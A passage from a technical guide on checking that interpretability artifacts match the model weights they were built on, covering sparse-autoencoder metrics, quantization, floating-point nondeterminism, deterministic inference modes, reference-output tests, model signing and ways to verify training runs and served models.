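This scale makes results look better than they are, because setting a whole layer to zero increases the loss so much. For the Mistral chat model, it raises the loss from 1.70 to 10.37, so the denominator is 8.67. An autoencoder that recovers 99% of that difference still adds 0.087 to the loss, which raises perplexity by about 9%. *SAEs usually transfer between base and chat models* itself calls the zero baseline very unrealistic for the residual stream. Reporting the increase in loss directly is more informative.

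Even a very low substituted loss doesn't prove that the model is the right one. *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders* kept the autoencoder fixed and fine-tuned the language model around it with LoRA adapters, which closed 30% to 55% of the gap between the substituted loss and the ordinary loss. The altered model therefore had a lower substituted loss than the model the autoencoder was trained on, so anyone using that loss to choose between them would pick the wrong weights.

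None of these checks tests whether a checkpoint is labeled correctly. The corrupted step-1,000 file of the standard Pythia-2.8B held nearly the same weights as the finished deduplicated model, so an autoencoder trained on the deduplicated model would probably have passed every check on the corrupted file.

The most useful check for a published result is to compare the strengths of the features it relies on with stored values. For example, a researcher could record the strengths of ten named features on 500 fixed tokens, including tokens where each feature is strong, tokens where it is weak and tokens where it is off. These 5,000 numbers take up 20 kilobytes. A reader who gets different values knows that something relevant has changed, whether the weights, the layer, the tokenizer or the centring. The comparison needs a small tolerance because rounding can differ between machines even with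 identical files.

### How a good average can hide a lost feature

Many papers rely on a few features, while the usual scores average over all features and tokens. Suppose an activation has a length of 100, so its squared length is 10,000, and the autoencoder normally leaves 20% of that, or 2,000, unexplained. Losing a feature of strength 5 adds roughly 25, or about 1%, to the error on a token where the feature should be active. If the feature is active on one token in a thousand, the average error rises by about 0.001%, which is too little to notice.

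The missing feature is just as hard to detect from the average loss. If it raises the model's loss by 1.0 on each of those tokens, the average rises by 0.001. On Mistral's scale, the loss recovered would drop by about 0.01 percentage points.

Weak features are the easiest to lose. Duan sorted Gemma's features into four equal groups by peak strength. At six bits, 92% of the strongest group survived, but only 5% of the weakest did. Rare features weren't especially fragile once Duan accounted for their strength. But the study included only features that were active on more than one token in a thousand (7,144 of Gemma's 16,384), so it doesn't show whether the very rare features that safety researchers often look for are especially fragile.

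A high survival rate can also be misleading for an analysis that needs several features at once. At seven bits, 81.3% of Gemma's features survived. If an analysis used ten features picked at random, and each survived independently, the chance that all ten survived would be 0.813¹⁰, or about one in eight. Researchers usually pick strong, clear features, so the real odds are probably better.

Quantization can also change what models write. *Saying, Not Knowing* (2026) tested whether small quantized models could still define rare words. At about four bits per weight, five of the model files, all with 4 billion parameters or fewer, were significantly worse at this, although such models could still use the words. The loss may not show up in perplexity, which depends much more on common words.

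### Using an artifact on another model anyway

A mismatch doesn't prove that a result is wrong, and reusing artifacts can save a lot of training. The Mistral autoencoders took 800 million tokens each to train. The researchers adapted the base model's autoencoder to the chat model by training it on 5 million more tokens, 0.6% of the original amount. It then matched an autoencoder trained from scratch, even on the outlier tokens. They didn't check whether its features were as easy to interpret.

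Artifacts can transfer even between models of different sizes. Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, fitted an affine map from one model's residual stream to another's and used it to transfer sparse autoencoder weights. They concluded that small and large models represent text in very similar ways. Probes and steering vectors transferred with such a map also worked well. But these transfers depend on the map, which a researcher who loads the wrong model by accident doesn't have.

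The amount of new testing should depend on the claim. If a paper reports that an autoencoder explains most of the variance in a chat model's activations, recomputing the average scores on the new weights is enough. If it claims that one feature detects deception, someone needs to test that feature on labelled examples from the new model and read the texts where it is most active. For a steering result, the test should include a random vector of the same length, because adding a large enough vector in any direction will change what a model writes.

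## Why the same fingerprint can give different numbers

Two researchers whose model fingerprints match have the same stored weights, configuration and tokenizer, but they may still get slightly different activations for the same text. The files don't determine the numerical precision of the calculations or the order in which the computer adds numbers, and both affect the result.

### Sums that depend on their order

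In ordinary arithmetic, (a + b) + c always equals a + (b + c). On a computer it may not, because the computer rounds after each addition. BF16 keeps eight significant binary digits, so between 256 and 512 it can represent only the even integers. The sum of 256 and 1 falls halfway between 256 and 258, and the usual rule for ties rounds it down to 256. The order therefore matters:

(256 + 1) + 1 = 256 + 1 = 256

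256 + (1 + 1) = 256 + 2 = 258

The same thing happens with fractions. Yuan, Li and colleagues add 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1.0 in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (2025). In BF16, the total is about 1.0078 if the two small numbers are added first and exactly 1 if one of them is added to 1.0 first. In 32-bit arithmetic (FP32), both orders give the same bits.

GPUs usually add up the products in a matrix multiplication in 32 bits and round to BF16 only at the end, which hides most differences caused by the order of addition. But if the 32-bit total is very close to the boundary between two BF16 values, a tiny difference can change which way it rounds. The result then moves by a whole BF16 step, or 0.4% to 0.8% of its value. A model calculates so many of these totals for each token that some are bound to land near a boundary. Rounding differences of this kind also kept Li's retraining runs from reproducing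 the published Pythia weights exactly.

### The number format after loading

Updating the Transformers library can change the number format even if the script and files stay the same. Version 4 loaded weights in 32 bits by default, whatever format the file used, according to an older Hugging Face guide. The notes for a release candidate of version 5 list a new default, "auto", as a breaking change. According to the current documentation, the library now takes the format from config.json or, if the file doesn't specify one, from the first floating-point weight in the checkpoint.

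The change doesn't affect GPT-2, whose file already holds 32-bit weights. Pythia-2.8B's 5.68-gigabyte file uses two bytes per weight, so a script that names no format would have computed in 32 bits under version 4 and should compute in 16 under version 5. The stored weights are the same, but intermediate results have larger rounding errors in 16 bits. Explicitly setting the format used before the update avoids mixing precisions when adding to an older activation cache.

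Even an explicitly requested format may not take effect. Hugging Face's *Honor a concrete dtype in AutoModel for composite checkpoints* fixed a bug in which the library silently kept the saved format instead of the requested one for some models that combine text with other inputs, such as Qwen3.5. Recording the format of the weights in the loaded model is therefore safer than recording the argument in the script.

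### Why the batch size matters

The programs that carry out a model's operations on a GPU, called kernels, normally add numbers in a fixed order when they process text, but that order can depend on the size of the input. Varying outputs are commonly blamed on the GPU adding up the results of parallel work in whatever order they finish. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, shows that this explanation is mostly wrong for language models. The AI company repeated one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU and got identical bits each time.

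*CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a row of four numbers to add up. If the row arrives alone, the kernel splits it between two of the GPU's cores to keep both busy, and computes (a + b) + (c + d). If four rows arrive together, each core can take whole rows, so the kernel adds from left to right, as ((a + b) + c) + d. The first row's total can then differ in its last bits, even though the other rows aren't part of that sum.

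Thinking Machines Lab multiplied one row by a matrix, first alone and then in a batch of 2,048 rows, and one of the results differed by 1,669. The running totals in this calculation can reach about a billion, so the difference is under two parts per million of that.

Attention results also depend on how the software divides up a text. Suppose a kernel processes earlier tokens in blocks of 32, so that 128 tokens take four blocks. If 80 of those tokens are already in the model's cache and 48 are new, and the kernel handles the two groups separately, it uses three blocks for the first group and two for the second. The extra block changes the order in which the kernel adds values, so a probe that reads activations while a model generates text can get slightly different values from one that reads the finished text in a single pass.

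The several attention implementations available in Transformers also add numbers in different orders, even when the batch is the same. When a large model runs with tensor parallelism, each GPU computes part of a sum and the software combines the parts, so moving from two GPUs to four regroups the additions. Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch*, note that this can change a model's output even when the model always picks the most likely token. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) also names the GPU model, driver version and library updates as causes.

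### How far the outputs drift

Yuan and colleagues measured the effect on four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They ran each model in 12 setups that varied the type of GPU (two types), the number of GPUs (two or four) and the batch size (8, 16 or 32). The models used greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely next token, so in exact arithmetic each model would have produced the same text in all 12 setups. The table gives the standard deviation of accuracy across the setups, in percentage points, on two sets of math problems.

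| Model | AIME'24, BF16 | AIME'24, FP32 | MATH500, BF16 | MATH500, FP32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 9.15 | 0 | 1.04 | 0.12 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 4.60 | 0 | 1.59 | 0.23 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.71 | 0 | 0.83 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.92 | 0 | 0.94 | 0.13 |

The 9.15 points amount to fewer than three answers, because AIME'24 has only 30 problems. The first two models also write long chains of reasoning, which give small differences more chances to change a token. In BF16, the first model's text diverged between setups on over 90% of MATH500 problems, but its accuracy varied by only about one point. In FP32, its text diverged on 2.2% of the problems.

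One of Yuan and colleagues' examples shows how small the initial difference can be. In one run the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%, and in another it gave both about 46.6%, with "have" slightly ahead. The ratio of the first two probabilities is 1.133, which corresponds to a gap of 0.125 between the model's output scores (logits), exactly one BF16 step for scores between 16 and 32. A single rounding step was probably enough to produce a tie, after which the two answers diverged.

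Thinking Machines Lab asked Qwen3-235B to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times with greedy decoding and got 80 different completions. All 1,000 runs were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 runs diverged from the other eight, with the 992 saying Feynman was born in Queens and the eight saying New York City. Most of the 80 versions must have diverged later.

In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They ran 350 requests one at a time, then ran them again on a busy server that grouped requests into changing batches. The two outputs for a request often matched for the first few hundred tokens. After the first mismatch, most pairs had almost no consecutive matching tokens, because the model was now continuing a different text.

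### Deterministic modes and what they cost

Thinking Machines Lab fixed this by writing kernels that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. With these batch-invariant kernels, all 1,000 completions about Feynman were identical. In a separate speed test with Qwen3-8B, generating 1,000 short texts took 26 seconds with the ordinary kernels, 55 seconds with the first deterministic version, and 42 seconds with a later version that had an improved attention kernel.

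Later measurements of the cost vary widely:

- LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) gives an average slowdown of about 34% for SGLang, a program for serving language models.
- Gond and colleagues found that one request for deterministic output in a batch of 11 cut SGLang's speed for the whole batch from 931 tokens a second to about 415.
- Zhao and colleagues measured losses of up to 74% in throughput with batch-invariant kernels on larger models.
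- *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes kernels that give identical bits in training and inference, and calls their overhead minimal.

The last figure is the developer's own assessment of kernels it wrote for its model. The range suggests that the overhead depends mostly on how much work has gone into the kernels, so the older figures may not reflect the overhead a researcher would see now.

The two main open serving programs, vLLM and SGLang, now have deterministic modes. vLLM's *Batch Invariance* still describes its mode as a beta feature, enabled by setting `VLLM_BATCH_INVARIANT` to 1. It works on some AMD and Intel hardware and on NVIDIA GPUs with compute capability 8.0 or higher (earlier vLLM documentation required 9.0). The tested models include several that interpretability researchers use, such as Llama 3.1 and the chat version of Gemma 2 2B. SGLang's *Deterministic Inference* describes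 an `--enable-deterministic-inference` flag. With a fixed seed, this mode also makes random sampling repeatable, and SGLang includes a test that should report only one unique sample.

Such a test is worth running on one's own machine. *Investigating Flaky `test_eagle_dp`*, by monishver11, describes a vLLM test that should produce identical text with and without speculative decoding, in which the model checks several draft tokens at once. With batch invariance on, the test passed on other hardware but failed intermittently on L4 GPUs.

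These modes also don't make results match across different machines. Zhao and colleagues exclude changes of hardware, kernel version, number format and tensor-parallel layout from their guarantee. Zhang and colleagues wrote kernels that give bit-identical results for different numbers of GPUs, but a reader with another type of GPU may still get different values.

Most interpretability work doesn't need a serving program, because the researcher controls the batches herself. She can make use of a weaker property than batch invariance. Write F_n for a kernel that processes a batch X of n inputs, and P for any reordering of them. Zhao and colleagues call the kernel position-invariant if

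F_n(PX) = P·F_n(X)

This means an input gets the same result anywhere in the batch as long as the batch's shape stays the same. Most standard kernels have this property, although some attention kernels that split long texts don't. So if she pads every batch to the same number of texts and the same length, each text should get the same activations regardless of the other texts in the batch. The padding wastes some computation, but she can keep the fast kernels.

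For small models, FP32 is often simpler. According to Yuan and colleagues, it roughly doubles the memory and time, and makes differences much smaller without removing them. Their compromise, LayerCast, stores the weights in BF16 and converts each one to FP32 just before using it. This takes 34% less memory than full FP32, and fewer than 3.4% of the MATH500 examples diverged with it.

### Effects on interpretability results

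Rounding differences rarely matter for an average over thousands of tokens, such as an autoencoder's reconstruction error, but they can change whether a single feature is active on a single token. Suppose rounding moves an activation of length 100 by 0.5 in a random direction. In a model of width 2,304, the shift along a typical feature direction of length 1 is about 0.5/√2,304, or 0.01. That could switch the feature on or off only if its value was already within about 0.01 of the threshold. If a paper's argument depends on a feature being active on a particular token, it helps to report how far above the threshold the feature's value was.

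Generated text is a bigger problem, because once one token changes, the model's input is different from then on. If two texts have diverged before token 300, their activations at that token come from different sentences, and you can't learn anything about the arithmetic by comparing them. Generating the text once, saving its token IDs, and running every later analysis on those IDs avoids this problem.

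Steering experiments have to generate new text, because they measure what the model writes after someone adds a vector to its activations. Some of the change may come from rounding alone, especially in long answers. Running the unsteered model at two or three batch sizes shows how much the text changes without steering, which gives a baseline for the effect.

### Comparing reference outputs

Matching files don't guarantee matching numbers, so it helps to publish reference values along with the fingerprint. The person who makes an artifact can run a few fixed prompts through the model and save the token IDs, the activations at the artifact's site, and the output scores. A reader can then run the same token IDs and check that the results match the published values within a stated tolerance.

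The files can be small. Four prompts of 64 tokens in a model of width 2,304 give about 2.4 megabytes of 32-bit activations. The output scores take more space because there is one for every token in the vocabulary. With a vocabulary of 256,000, the scores for all 256 positions take 262 megabytes, but saving only the scores for the last token of each prompt takes about four megabytes.

OLMo-core, the software for training the OLMo language models, does a test of this kind when it converts a checkpoint to the Hugging Face format. OLMo Core's *Source code for olmo_core.nn.hf.convert_checkpoint* shows the steps. The program picks 60 random token IDs, runs them through the original model and the converted one, and compares every output score. If a is the converted model's score and b is the original's, the check passes only if

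|a − b| ≤ 0.0001 + 0.0001·|b|

for every token in the vocabulary at every position. For a score of 20, the allowed difference is 0.0021. One BF16 step at that size is 0.125, about 60 times as much, so a single score that rounded the other way in BF16 would make the check fail. The developers reduce that risk by running the check on the CPU by default and switching the original model to PyTorch's own attention code, which a log message says will make validation "less likely to fail".

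A debugging option also records the inputs and outputs of modules inside both models and logs the average difference for each pair it can match. This helps a developer find the first layer where the models differ, but the pass or fail result depends only on the final scores. A sparse autoencoder needs a separate tolerance for the activations at its site, because a subtracted mean doesn't show up in the final scores.

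OLMo-core runs both models side by side, so it can use new random tokens each time. A published reference needs fixed tokens because the reader can do only one of the two runs.

### Setting the tolerance

Repeating exactly the same run is a poor way to set a tolerance. On one machine with one batch size, the repeats will probably be identical, which suggests a tolerance of zero, and the first reader with another GPU will fail the test. The repeated runs have to vary the things that readers are likely to vary. One way to do this is:

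1. Run the prompts once with the recorded settings and save each token's activation, b.
2. Repeat the run with other batch sizes, another attention implementation and, if possible, another type of GPU. For each token, compute the relative difference r = ‖a − b‖ / ‖b‖, where a is the new activation.
3. Compute r for the models that somebody is most likely to load by mistake, such as the chat version, a neighbouring checkpoint or an 8-bit copy.
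4. Set the tolerance above the largest r from step 2 and below the values from step 3.

Suppose, with invented figures, that harmless changes in BF16 give values of r up to 0.6%, while the chat version gives 8% and a neighbouring checkpoint gives 0.5%. A tolerance of 1% would reject the chat version but accept the neighbouring checkpoint, and no tolerance could reject that checkpoint without also rejecting some harmless rounding differences. Repeating all the runs in FP32 might reduce the harmless differences to 0.001%, and a tolerance of 0.01% would then reject both wrong models. Storing an FP32 reference is therefore useful even if the analysis uses BF16.

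Mixture-of-experts models send each token to a few of many sub-networks, so a rounding difference can change which sub-networks handle a token and alter its activation a lot. OLMo-core logs a warning that one type of mixture-of-experts model may drop some activations and fail the check. For mixture-of-experts models, it may be better to require that, say, 99% of tokens fall within the tolerance than to judge by the worst token.

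A reference test covers only what its prompts exercise. A sixty-token prompt can't reveal a wrong attention window that is several thousand tokens long. OLMo-core lets developers shorten the window for the test, but it sets the same short window in both models, so the check would still pass if the converted configuration had the wrong length. The test also starts from token IDs, so it doesn't check the tokenizer.

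A test on prompts can also miss changes that affect only rare tokens. Four prompts of 64 tokens each use at most 256 rows of an embedding matrix that may have 256,000. When the owners of the Dutch BERT added characters to its vocabulary, a test on prompts without those characters would probably have passed with either version. A digest of the weights would have caught that change, and it would also catch an edit to a single weight that was too small to exceed the test's tolerance.

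If the digests match but the reference test fails, the number format is the first thing to check, followed by the attention code and the library version. Rerunning the prompts in FP32 with the recorded batch size is a quick way to narrow down the cause. A difference caused by rounding should shrink by a factor of hundreds or more, while one caused by a wrong layer or a subtracted mean will stay about the same size.

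## Trusting a fingerprint that someone else reports

If a reader downloads a model and computes the same digest that a paper reports, she has checked the model's integrity, meaning that her bytes match that digest. She needs separate evidence of authenticity, meaning that the digest came from the lab that made the model and not from someone posing as the lab. She needs further evidence of use, meaning that the researcher ran these weights to get the published result.

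### A digest stored beside its file

Many publishers put a manifest of digests in the same repository as the files it describes. If a download breaks off or a disk fails, the damaged file won't match the manifest. But an attacker who takes over the owner's account can replace the weights and update the manifest with the new files' digests, and the check will pass. The strength of SHA-256 doesn't prevent this, because the attacker doesn't need two files with the same digest.

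The reader therefore needs a digest from somewhere the attacker can't edit when replacing the weights, such as a published paper or a copy she saved last year. A commit hash printed in the paper also works, because it fixes the contents of the Hub's pointer files, which include the digests. The pointer files alone aren't enough, because uploading new weights also changes them.

### How a publisher signs a model

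A digital signature lets a publisher vouch for many models without printing each digest in a paper. The publisher signs each model's manifest with a private key, which it keeps secret, and gives out a matching public key. Anyone can use the public key to check that the holder of the private key signed the manifest.

*An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a standard format for signing models from the Open Source Security Foundation. The signature is a separate file, so the publisher doesn't have to alter the model. It covers the weights, configuration and tokenizer together. If the publisher signed each file separately, someone could pair new weights with an old configuration, and both signatures would still be valid. Partly for this reason, the Coalition for Secure AI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025) recommends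 a single signed manifest.

A thief who gets a long-lived private key can sign anything until the owner notices. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* describes a way to avoid keeping such a key. With the hashing steps included, it goes roughly like this:

1. The publisher's program hashes every file and writes the manifest.
2. The publisher logs in with an ordinary account, and a certificate authority issues a certificate that links a new public key to that account. The certificate lasts just long enough to sign one model.
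3. The program signs the manifest and records the signature and certificate in a public log.
4. The publisher uploads the model with the signature, the certificate and a proof that the log contains the entry.
5. The reader's program checks all of these and then recomputes the digests of her files.

The reader has to specify whose signature she expects, because an attacker can sign a doctored model with his own account and the signature will still be valid.

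A program that verifies a model should check file names as well as digests. Each manifest entry has a file's path and its digest, according to Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore*. In-toto's *Statement layer specification*, which defines the format for these entries, matches files "purely by digest". A program that ignored the paths would accept a folder where someone had swapped the names of two signed configurations. The procedure from the Coalition for Secure AI avoids this by comparing each file with the entry for its path.

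A company can search the public log for signatures in its name that it didn't authorize. Sigstore presents this as protection against a rogue insider who releases models as if the company had signed them. The insider could still do this, but the signature would appear in the log, which helps only if somebody reads it. The format also allows self-signed certificates. Anyone can make one in any company's name, so a reader who relies on one has to get it from a source she already trusts.

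Publishers can also sign statements about how they trained a model or what it scored on a test. Readers still have to decide whether to believe these statements, but if one turns out to be false, they know who made it. A signature is not evidence that the model is good. If EleutherAI had signed the corrupted Pythia-2.8B files, the signatures would have passed every check. An insider could also alter the weights between the end of training and publication, so the Coalition for Secure AI suggests signing at both points.

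### Who signs models

According to NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*, since March 2025 the company has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue. One example is a copy of Meta's Llama 3.1 with a "Signed" badge. Readers can check the signature with NVIDIA's certificate to confirm that the copy is the one NVIDIA released. To find out whether it has Meta's weights, they would have to compare its tensor digests with those of Meta's own files.

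Users who follow NVIDIA's instructions download the model, signature and certificate from NGC. An attacker who controlled all of NGC could replace all three, just as an attacker could replace both a file and the manifest stored beside it. A user who saves the certificate once and reuses it for later downloads is better protected.

IBM signs its Granite models but calls the feature experimental. To check a signature, the user has to enter the email address Granite.Preview@ibm.com and the URL of IBM's login service, so she needs a trustworthy source for both. The check also requires that she hasn't added or removed any files, apart from Git's own.

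In an experiment, Kaggle, Google's site for sharing models and datasets, automatically signed models when people uploaded them. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) says this would mean people no longer had to guess whether a model came from Meta or from a spoofed account. But Kaggle would both confirm the uploader's identity and make the signature, so readers would have to trust Kaggle as well as the uploader.

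Most people who publish lenses and sparse autoencoders don't record a digest at all. Signing still seems to be uncommon among them, even though the open-source model-signing tool can sign a folder with one command.

### From the disk to the GPU

Another program could overwrite a checkpoint after a script verifies it but before the script loads it, so the file that runs may not be the one that was checked. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends verifying a model right after download and again just before loading. It is safer still to read the file into memory once, then hash that copy and build the tensors from it.

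Sentry, Gan and Ghodsi's system for hashing on the GPU, checks the weights after they reach the GPU. The publisher's program computes the digests on its GPU and signs them. The user's program loads the model, recomputes the digests in GPU memory and compares them with the signed ones. This catches changes made in transit, on the hub or on the user's disk. Signing took about 9 milliseconds with one digest for the whole model. With a digest for each of ResNet152's 932 layers, it took 38 milliseconds, and the signed record grew from 558 bytes to about 294 kilobytes.

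Checking on the GPU matters most for systems that send data straight from storage to GPU memory, because ordinary hashing programs run on the CPU and would never receive it. Gan and Ghodsi designed Sentry for this direct route, but their tests used a compatibility mode that still passes data through the CPU's memory, so they did not measure the direct route's speed.

Sentry only works on NVIDIA GPUs, and its guarantee doesn't cover changes made after the weights arrive. If a researcher verifies a model and then merges an adapter, or forgets to remove a steering vector from an earlier experiment, her results come from a different model. Gan and Ghodsi assume that the user's checking program is secure, but an attacker who controls the machine could make that program print "verified". They suggest that secure enclaves, which isolate a computation from the rest of the machine, could reduce the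 need for this assumption.

### Finding where two runs diverge

Checking a fingerprint when a model loads convinces only the person who runs the check. A customer who pays a company to run a model needs other evidence that the company used the right weights. A cryptographic proof can provide this, but according to Arun and colleagues, producing one takes at least 10,000 times as much work as the computation it proves. For a model with 125 million parameters, proving one forward pass takes over a minute.

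Their system, Verde, is much cheaper. A client gives the same job to two or more providers, and if the results differ, the client finds out who made the error without repeating the whole job. Suppose two providers train a model for 8,000 steps from the same initial weights and return different final digests:

1. Each provider has saved a checkpoint every 400 steps and sends the client the 20 digests. They agree up to step 2,400 and differ at step 2,800.
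2. Both repeat those 400 steps and hash a checkpoint every 20 steps. This narrows the dispute to 20 steps.
3. Both repeat the 20 steps and hash the result of each one. The client now knows the first step on which they disagree.
4. Both repeat that step and hash the inputs and outputs of every operation in it, such as each matrix multiplication. The client finds the first operation whose hashes differ.
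5. If the providers agree on that operation's inputs but not its output, the client performs the operation and sees who was wrong.

Each provider repeats 421 of the 8,000 steps, or about 5%. If the providers disagree about an input that comes from the starting checkpoint, such as a weight matrix, each must prove that its version belongs to the checkpoint they both accepted. A provider who had substituted other weights would fail this check. The same method works for running a finished model, where the search begins with the operations.

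The guarantee requires at least one honest provider. If all the providers return the same wrong answer, there is no dispute and the client accepts it. That could happen if they colluded or all rented machines from the same faulty data centre.

Honest providers must also produce exactly the same bits, or a rounding difference would cause the search to wrongly identify one of them as dishonest. Arun and colleagues therefore wrote operations that always add numbers in the same order. These took 58% longer than the standard ones when running Llama-1B on an A100 GPU, and 98% longer for Llama-8B. They support only 32-bit arithmetic on a single GPU, so they can't yet run a model too large for one GPU. The client also pays for every job at least twice.

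### Re-running random segments

A verifier who can tolerate small differences doesn't need exact bits. In *SciCheck*, Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues (2026) tested a method for checking that a scientist really carried out a training run. The scientist divides the run into segments of 50 steps. For each segment, she saves the weights and optimizer state at the start, the list of training examples, and the weights at the end. After each pass through the data, she commits to these records by publishing a single digest of them, so she can't change them later.

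The verifier then draws ten segments at random and repeats them. If a segment starts at weights w, the scientist's record has it ending at w′ and the verifier's own run ends at ŵ, the error is

e = ‖ŵ − w′‖ / ‖ŵ − w‖

The error is near 0 if the scientist ran the segment as reported. It is exactly 1 if they skipped the segment and recorded the same weights at both ends, because then w′ = w. The verifier rejects the run if any segment's error exceeds a tolerance.

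The chance that every draw misses the fakes follows the same rule as for sampled weights. With 10% fake segments and ten draws, it is at most 0.9¹⁰, or 35%. Getting it below 5% takes 29 draws. In the experiments, between 31% and 49% of runs with 10% fake segments passed, depending on the type of network, and none passed when half the run was fake. The 49% rate was mostly due to unlucky draws. But in one case the verifier drew a segment that the scientist had abandoned after 35 of its 50 steps, and the segment still passed. Its error was 0.58, within that network's tolerance of 0.65, which was loose because the network's GPU operations didn't repeat exactly.

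Nguyen and colleagues also tried to detect fake runs from gradient statistics alone. None of their detectors did much better than chance, since a forger can copy statistics from genuine training. They could detect fake runs only by repeating part of the computation.

As described, the protocol doesn't require the checked segments to lead to the submitted model, so a scientist could train one model honestly and submit another. Nguyen and colleagues propose requiring each segment's final weights to match the next segment's starting weights, and the last segment's final weights to match the submitted model. This check needs only the digests, but they haven't implemented it.

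Random checks would have only a 1.5% to 12% chance of catching someone who tampers with a single segment, perhaps to plant a backdoor. The choice of segments to check must also stay secret until the scientist has committed the whole run, or she will know when it is safe to start cheating. The largest model tested had about 500,000 parameters. Repeating the ten segments took under 1.5 seconds, but full verification took 1.5 to 2.3 times as long as retraining, mostly because the verifier also trains a reference model.

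Random checks should be far more practical for interpretability, because computing activations doesn't require training. Suppose a researcher divides an activation cache into 1,000 blocks and publishes a digest of each. A reader picks 29 blocks at random, checks them against the digests, then recomputes them from the fingerprinted weights and compares the results, allowing for rounding differences. If 10% of the blocks came from another model, she would have about a 95% chance of picking at least one of them. Whether she noticed would depend on how much the two models' activations differed.

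### Models behind an interface

Someone who uses a model through an interface has only the labels that the provider reports. When a provider offers a dated name such as gpt-4o-2024-08-06, it promises to keep serving one version under that name. It makes no such promise for the plain name gpt-4o. OpenAI has also returned a value called system_fingerprint with its models' answers, which labels the server configuration and is meant to help users notice changes that could affect repeatability. Users can't recompute this value themselves. It may change even when the weights haven't, and users have only OpenAI's word that nothing important has changed while it stays the same.

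Sharif writes in a draft proposal for an internet standard that Sigstore covers stored model files but not the answers a model gives, and that no production system signs each answer together with the model's version. With such a signature, a customer would still have to trust the provider to report the version honestly, but could keep the signature as evidence.

If the weights are public, a user can compare the provider's answers with those from her own copy. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, did this for four of Meta's Llama models. They sent the same prompts to commercial services and to the reference weights, collected about ten answers per prompt, and tested whether the two sets could have come from the same distribution. In the summer of 2024, 11 of the 31 services differed from the reference. Quantization or different sampling settings can also change the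 distribution, so these results don't prove that those companies used the wrong checkpoint. The results are also two years old, and providers often change their systems.

Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, found that tests on text alone struggle when a provider quantizes the model or substitutes another for only some requests. Token probabilities are more informative when the provider reveals them. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, repeatedly requested a single token and averaged its reported log probability, which let them detect changes as small as one step of fine-tuning. A user can check whether a closed model has changed since last month by comparing it with her own earlier measurements, but she can't tell which weights the provider was using in either month.

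Readers can also credit public weights with a result that came from other weights. In April 2025, Meta released Llama 4 Maverick and advertised a high score on LMArena, a leaderboard where people vote between the answers of two anonymous chatbots. The score, which put Meta in second place, came from an experimental version tuned for conversation that Meta had not released. LMArena said that Meta should have made this clearer. It also added the released model to the leaderboard, where it ranked 32nd. Hashing a downloaded copy of Maverick could have confirmed that the copy was authentic and intact, but not that its weights had produced the advertised score. A leaderboard can prevent this confusion for open models by running the files itself and publishing their digests with the ranking.

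### Signatures of shared ancestry

A reader with an undocumented checkpoint may want to know which model it came from, and the lineage score of Thakur and Khoury can help. For each block, they multiply the matrix that leads out of the hidden units by the one that leads in:

M = W_out·W_in

Reordering the hidden units doesn't change this product, so the usual disguise has no effect. Even unrelated models have products with a similar component along the identity matrix I, so Thakur and Khoury remove it:

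R = M − (tr(M)/d)·I

Here tr(M) is the sum of M's diagonal entries and d is the model's width. The score is the average cosine similarity between the two models' R matrices, after matching up their blocks.

| Model compared with Llama 2 7B | Score |
|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B chat | 0.995 |
| Vicuna 7B | 0.996 |
| CodeLlama 7B | 0.336 |
| Seven independently trained models | 0.0004 or less |

CodeLlama scores lower because Meta trained it much further on code. The score also stayed high after compression in tests on small GPT-2 models, where copies with up to 70% of their weights removed scored at least 0.855. A distilled model, which is trained from scratch to imitate another model's outputs, scored about 0.002 because it inherits no weights.

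The score can't be used to distinguish closely related models, as the figures for the chat model and Vicuna show. It is also symmetric, so it doesn't show which model came first. Both models must have the same depth and width, and the reader needs the weights of both, so the score can't be computed for models available only through an interface.

Thakur and Khoury call two models related if their score is higher than that of every independently trained model in a comparison group. With seven models in the group, the method guarantees only that the chance of a false match is at most one in eight, although the gap in the table suggests a mistake is much less likely. An owner can also hide a model's ancestry, at some loss of performance. In one test on small networks, lowering the score to the threshold reduced performance by 1.5%, and getting it reliably below the threshold reduced performance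 by 12%.

A researcher whose digests don't match can use the score to decide what to do next. If it is near 1, she probably has a fine-tuned or compressed relative of the right model, and it is worth testing whether her autoencoder still works. If it is near 0, she should look for another copy of the weights.
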